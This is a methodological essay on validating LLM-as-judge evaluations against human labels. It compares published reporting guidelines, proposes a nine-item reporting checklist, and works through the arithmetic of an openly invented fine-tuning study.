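*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to define what the human and LLM annotators are assessing, share any rating scales they design, and justify any use of an LLM to replace human judgment. It recommends, but does not require, comparing a sample of the LLM's labels with those of human experts.

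Baltes and colleagues describe one way to produce the human labels. Two or three experts discuss a first batch and write down decision rules. They then label further batches separately, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and revise the rules. Once alpha has stayed above 0.8 for two or three batches, one person may label the rest. On sample size, the guidelines note only that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without justifying the number. A random sample of that size is too small to estimate sensitivity when the behaviour is rare.

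MedJUDGE, the framework that Li and colleagues propose for healthcare, sets stricter requirements for uses with higher clinical risk. For research and teaching, experts from a single site are enough. If a judge's output could directly affect a patient's care, MedJUDGE requires specialists from several institutions and a replication at another site. Li and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between experts before agreement between judge and experts. Researchers add experts until one more changes the agreement figure by less than about 0.05. This rule does not help them decide how many outputs to check.

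*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers AI companies' reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a model grades the answers, the company must at least disclose whether it compared the grader with human experts, with another automated grader, or with neither. For full credit, the company must report an agreement statistic or, if it made no comparison, briefly explain why.

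In STREAM's sample sentence for this item, three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones. The sentence covers both the sampling and the experts' qualifications, and many published checks don't report both. But a correlation can hide a large bias. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded student projects that teaching assistants had also marked. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but were on average 41 points lower out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks had the lowest correlation, 0.46, but were only 6 points lower on average. Reporting only the correlation, as STREAM's sample sentence does, would make Opus 5.5 look like the better grader.

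Governments have published guidance too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft voluntary guide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It was published by NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends validating a judge against human judgments on a representative sample and keeping the judge's logs. It mentions prediction-powered inference as an option but does not specify a sample size or a statistic.

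The NAAIMES document excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Most research on emergent misalignment, deception and jailbreaks therefore falls outside both.

| Proposal | What the judge is compared with | Statistic | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler | human labels, preferably for each model | sensitivity, specificity, Youden's J | none |
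| Norman and colleagues | labels in at least two benchmarks | kappa or alpha | position bias below 0.10 for very consistent judges |
| Baltes and colleagues | a sample labelled by experts | alpha or similar | alpha of 0.8 among raters |
| Li and colleagues | an expert panel scaled to risk | kappa or intraclass correlation | none for agreement |
| McCaslin and colleagues | experts, another grader, or a reason for neither | any suitable one | none |
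| NAAIMES | people, on a representative sample | not specified | none |

Setting a minimum kappa or alpha for judges is a poor idea, because both statistics depend on the base rate. The same judge could meet a threshold of 0.8 in one study and miss it in another. The disagreement over which statistic to report is easier to resolve, because readers can calculate most of the options from a table of counts.

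The two medical checklists fill some of the gaps. STARD, for studies of diagnostic tests, requires a cross-tabulation of the test results against the reference standard and a statement of whether the people assessing either one knew the result of the other. GRRAS, for studies of agreement between raters, covers how researchers chose the raters and subjects and whether the raters worked independently. An LLM judge, like a diagnostic test, replaces an expensive measurement with a cheap one, so these requirements apply with little change.

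### A list of nine items

The following list combines these proposals. Each item would have prevented or exposed a problem in a published check.

1. The exact judge model, its prompt, and the rule that turns its output into a label. The author who retested the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could no longer get the original judge, and the replacements gave very different rates. The rule should include the threshold and the treatment of refusals and unscored answers.

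2. How the researchers chose the outputs to label, and how many they labelled for each judge label and each condition. Readers could estimate corrected harm rates for Kumar and colleagues' models only because the paper explained that the sample was balanced by the judge's label. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of text retrieval, gives agreement separately for a random sample (92 of 99 answers, or 92.9%) and for everything its graders read (106 of 120, or 88.3%). On the 21 answers outside the random sample, agreement was therefore only 67%. Authors should also disclose whether they used the same labels to revise the judge's prompt.

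3. Who labelled the outputs, what expertise they had, and what stake they had in the result. Betley and colleagues gave only "our own assessment". Abeliuk and colleagues disclosed that most of their annotators were authors. They also disclosed that all the checked answers came from GPT-4o mini, which means that the check doesn't cover the judges' accuracy on other models.

4. What the labellers could not see: the judge's verdict, the condition, both or neither. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 looked far more accurate when the labellers had seen its suggestions. So's paper on profit instructions leaves both points open.

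5. Agreement between the human labellers before they discussed anything. For TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals, a figure from after the discussion alone would have hidden how hard the task was. In the text-retrieval study, two graders recorded their first grades independently and then discussed the 22 requests on which they differed, still without seeing the automated grade. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports the model's agreement with each of two human coders separately instead of constructing a consensus label afterwards.

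6. The full two-by-two table. The totals that Zhang and colleagues published fit almost any agreement rate. A single statistic can mislead as well. In *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), a medical study, the agreement between human reviewers was 86.9%, 0.904 or 0.612, depending on whether the authors used exact agreement, Gwet's AC1 or Krippendorff's alpha.

7. The judge's error rates in each condition. One judge of multi-turn jailbreaks agreed with people on most of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs but few of DeepSeek-7B's. Without separate error rates, readers also can't tell whether Lin and colleagues' defence was as effective as it looked.

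8. The corrected headline rate with its interval, or the reason for not giving one. Authors often call an uncorrected rate "conservative" without testing the assumption behind the word. Good reasons for leaving a rate uncorrected include having too few positives to estimate sensitivity, or making a claim that doesn't depend on the exact rate.

9. The labels themselves, with one row per output giving the condition, the judge's label and each person's label. With the published labels, readers can settle the contradiction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* about how many flagged outputs were harmful.

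### The list applied to an invented study

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on bad medical advice and compare it with a control, using 2,000 answers from each. Many papers would describe the human check in a sentence like this:

> We manually verified a sample of the judge's labels and found 93% agreement with human annotators.

A paragraph that follows the list could read:

> The judge was Model J (version of 4 May 2026), with the prompt in Appendix B, which we finalised before labelling began. It labelled each answer harmful or harmless, and we counted refusals as harmless. It flagged 12.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 2.0% of the control's. We selected 300 answers for humans to label: all 40 flagged answers from the control and random samples of the other three groups in the table. We paid two nurses, who had no other role in the project, to label all 300 without seeing the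 judge's labels or knowing which model wrote each answer. Before any discussion they agreed on 285 (95%, kappa 0.89). A third nurse, also blind to both, settled the other 15. After weighting, the judge's sensitivity was 83% for the fine-tuned model and 100% for the control, and its specificity was 98.6% and 99.5%. The corrected harmful rates are 13.0% (95% interval 11.1% to 18.5%) and 1.5% (1.5% to 5.1%), a difference of 11.5 points (7.4 to 17.0). These intervals include uncertainty from the choice of answers to label, but not from the choice of questions. Our repository contains every label.

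| Model | Judge's label | Answers | Labelled by people | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | harmful | 240 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | harmless | 1,760 | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Control | harmful | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Control | harmless | 1,960 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The 93% agreement in the short version is correct, because the judge and humans agree on 280 of the 300 sampled answers. But the sample has a much higher share of flagged answers than the full set. Over all 4,000 answers, the estimated agreement is 98%. Neither figure shows that the judge missed about one in six of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers.

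The corrected rate for the fine-tuned model is (72 × 3 + 2 × 22) / 2,000 = 13.0%, because each flagged answer that people read represents three flagged answers, and each cleared answer they read represents 22 cleared ones. One more miss among the cleared answers they read would raise the rate to 14.1%, which is why the interval extends so far upwards. The intervals combine a Wilson interval for each group, which works better with small counts than the usual formula. The control's rate can't be below 1.5%, because people read every flagged answer and found 30 harmful ones among 2,000 answers in total. It could be higher, because they read only 100 of the 1,960 cleared answers, too few to rule out misses among the rest.

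### What it costs, and when less is enough

At three minutes per answer, 300 answers take 15 hours per annotator. The two nurses would need 30 hours between them, and the third would need 45 minutes. Reading all 4,000 answers would take 200 hours per person. Technical material takes longer. In one of STREAM's sample texts, graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question, so 300 would take 40 hours. At 20 minutes each, 300 agent transcripts would take 100 hours per annotator, more than many teams could spare.

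Most of the nine items require no extra labelling. A team that labels any outputs can record how it chose them, hide the judge's verdict from the labellers, and publish the counts with almost no extra work.

The amount of labelling should depend on the claim. To show that a behaviour occurs, researchers need to read only a few transcripts carefully. To compare conditions, they need blind labels from each one, and to report a rate, they need the whole list. To claim that a behaviour is rare, they should mostly label outputs that the judge did not flag.

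MedJUDGE's principle of scaling the check to the possible harm is also useful, particularly for deciding who should label the outputs. An academic paper on a new phenomenon can reasonably rely on labels from its own authors if they label blind. If a company cites a judge's scores as a reason to release a model, people outside the company should label at least some of the outputs.

### Objections

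Small teams may not be able to spare even 30 hours. NAAIMES acknowledges that evaluators with few resources may have to prioritise, but does not say which steps should come first. The sampling rule, the blinding and the table of counts seem the best candidates, because they take little time and the other figures are hard to interpret without them. A team can also have the second annotator label only 100 of the 300 outputs, which takes 5 hours instead of 15 and still gives a rough estimate of human agreement. A small check will produce a wide interval, but the team can make a more modest claim to match.

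Reading harmful outputs can distress annotators, and a standard that requires more human labels increases their exposure. Sampling limits that exposure. In the invented study, each annotator reads 300 answers instead of 4,000, and about a third of the 300 are harmful. Annotators should be free to skip an output or stop altogether. Researchers then need to report how many outputs annotators skipped, because the skipped ones are probably among the worst and leaving them out would make the model look safer. Baltes and colleagues advise planning human validation early, partly because it may need ethical approval.

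Some outputs are too dangerous to publish, for example because they contain working instructions for a weapon, but their labels seldom are. A file that lists each output's condition and labels under an arbitrary ID number is enough to recompute every figure in the model paragraph without revealing any text. Readers can use it to check the arithmetic, but not whether the labels are right. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from it in the published report.

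The judge may also be better than the people available to check it. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), on automated marking of programming homework, reports a kappa of 0.77 between two instructors, but 0.87 and 0.84 between the system and each instructor. The paper does not conclude that the system is superior, because the 130 scores came from only five students and a single run of the system. Abeliuk and colleagues also found that the judge agreed with humans more than humans agreed with each other, which they attribute to comparing the judge with an average of three ratings.

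If a judge is more accurate than the labellers, better-qualified people should side with it when they review the disagreements without knowing which label came from the judge. They also need to review some of the outputs on which judge and labellers agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Researchers can then report the expert labels alongside the originals. Because the judge may be right, researchers should publish the disagreements rather than skip the check.

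### Whether checklists change what authors do

Authors can fill in a checklist without doing careful work. STREAM explicitly sets a standard for the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a company can satisfy it by describing a poor test well. Partly for this reason, most of the items proposed here require numbers instead of a yes or no. An author can tick a box marked "validated against humans" after glancing at ten outputs, but it is harder to produce four counts per condition that add up and match the released labels.

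A review by Evertz and colleagues, cited by Baltes and colleagues, gives some evidence of how authors report without such standards. It covered 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall specific to LLMs, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three AI companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. Scores for individual tests were much lower than this combined score. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met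 at most 11 of 23.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores are only a baseline. Guidelines may have had some influence in software engineering. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) cites recent guidelines on LLMs in that field among its reasons for measuring how well an LLM annotator agreed with people. The study then used the LLM's labels only where agreement was high enough. The researchers might have done the same without the guidelines.

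A better test would score reports published since STREAM appeared and compare them with the 2025 baseline. Better scores would not prove that STREAM caused the change, because companies may have improved their reporting for other reasons. The three people who wrote the baseline study also helped write STREAM, so people with no stake in STREAM should do the new scoring, ideally without knowing which reports came first.
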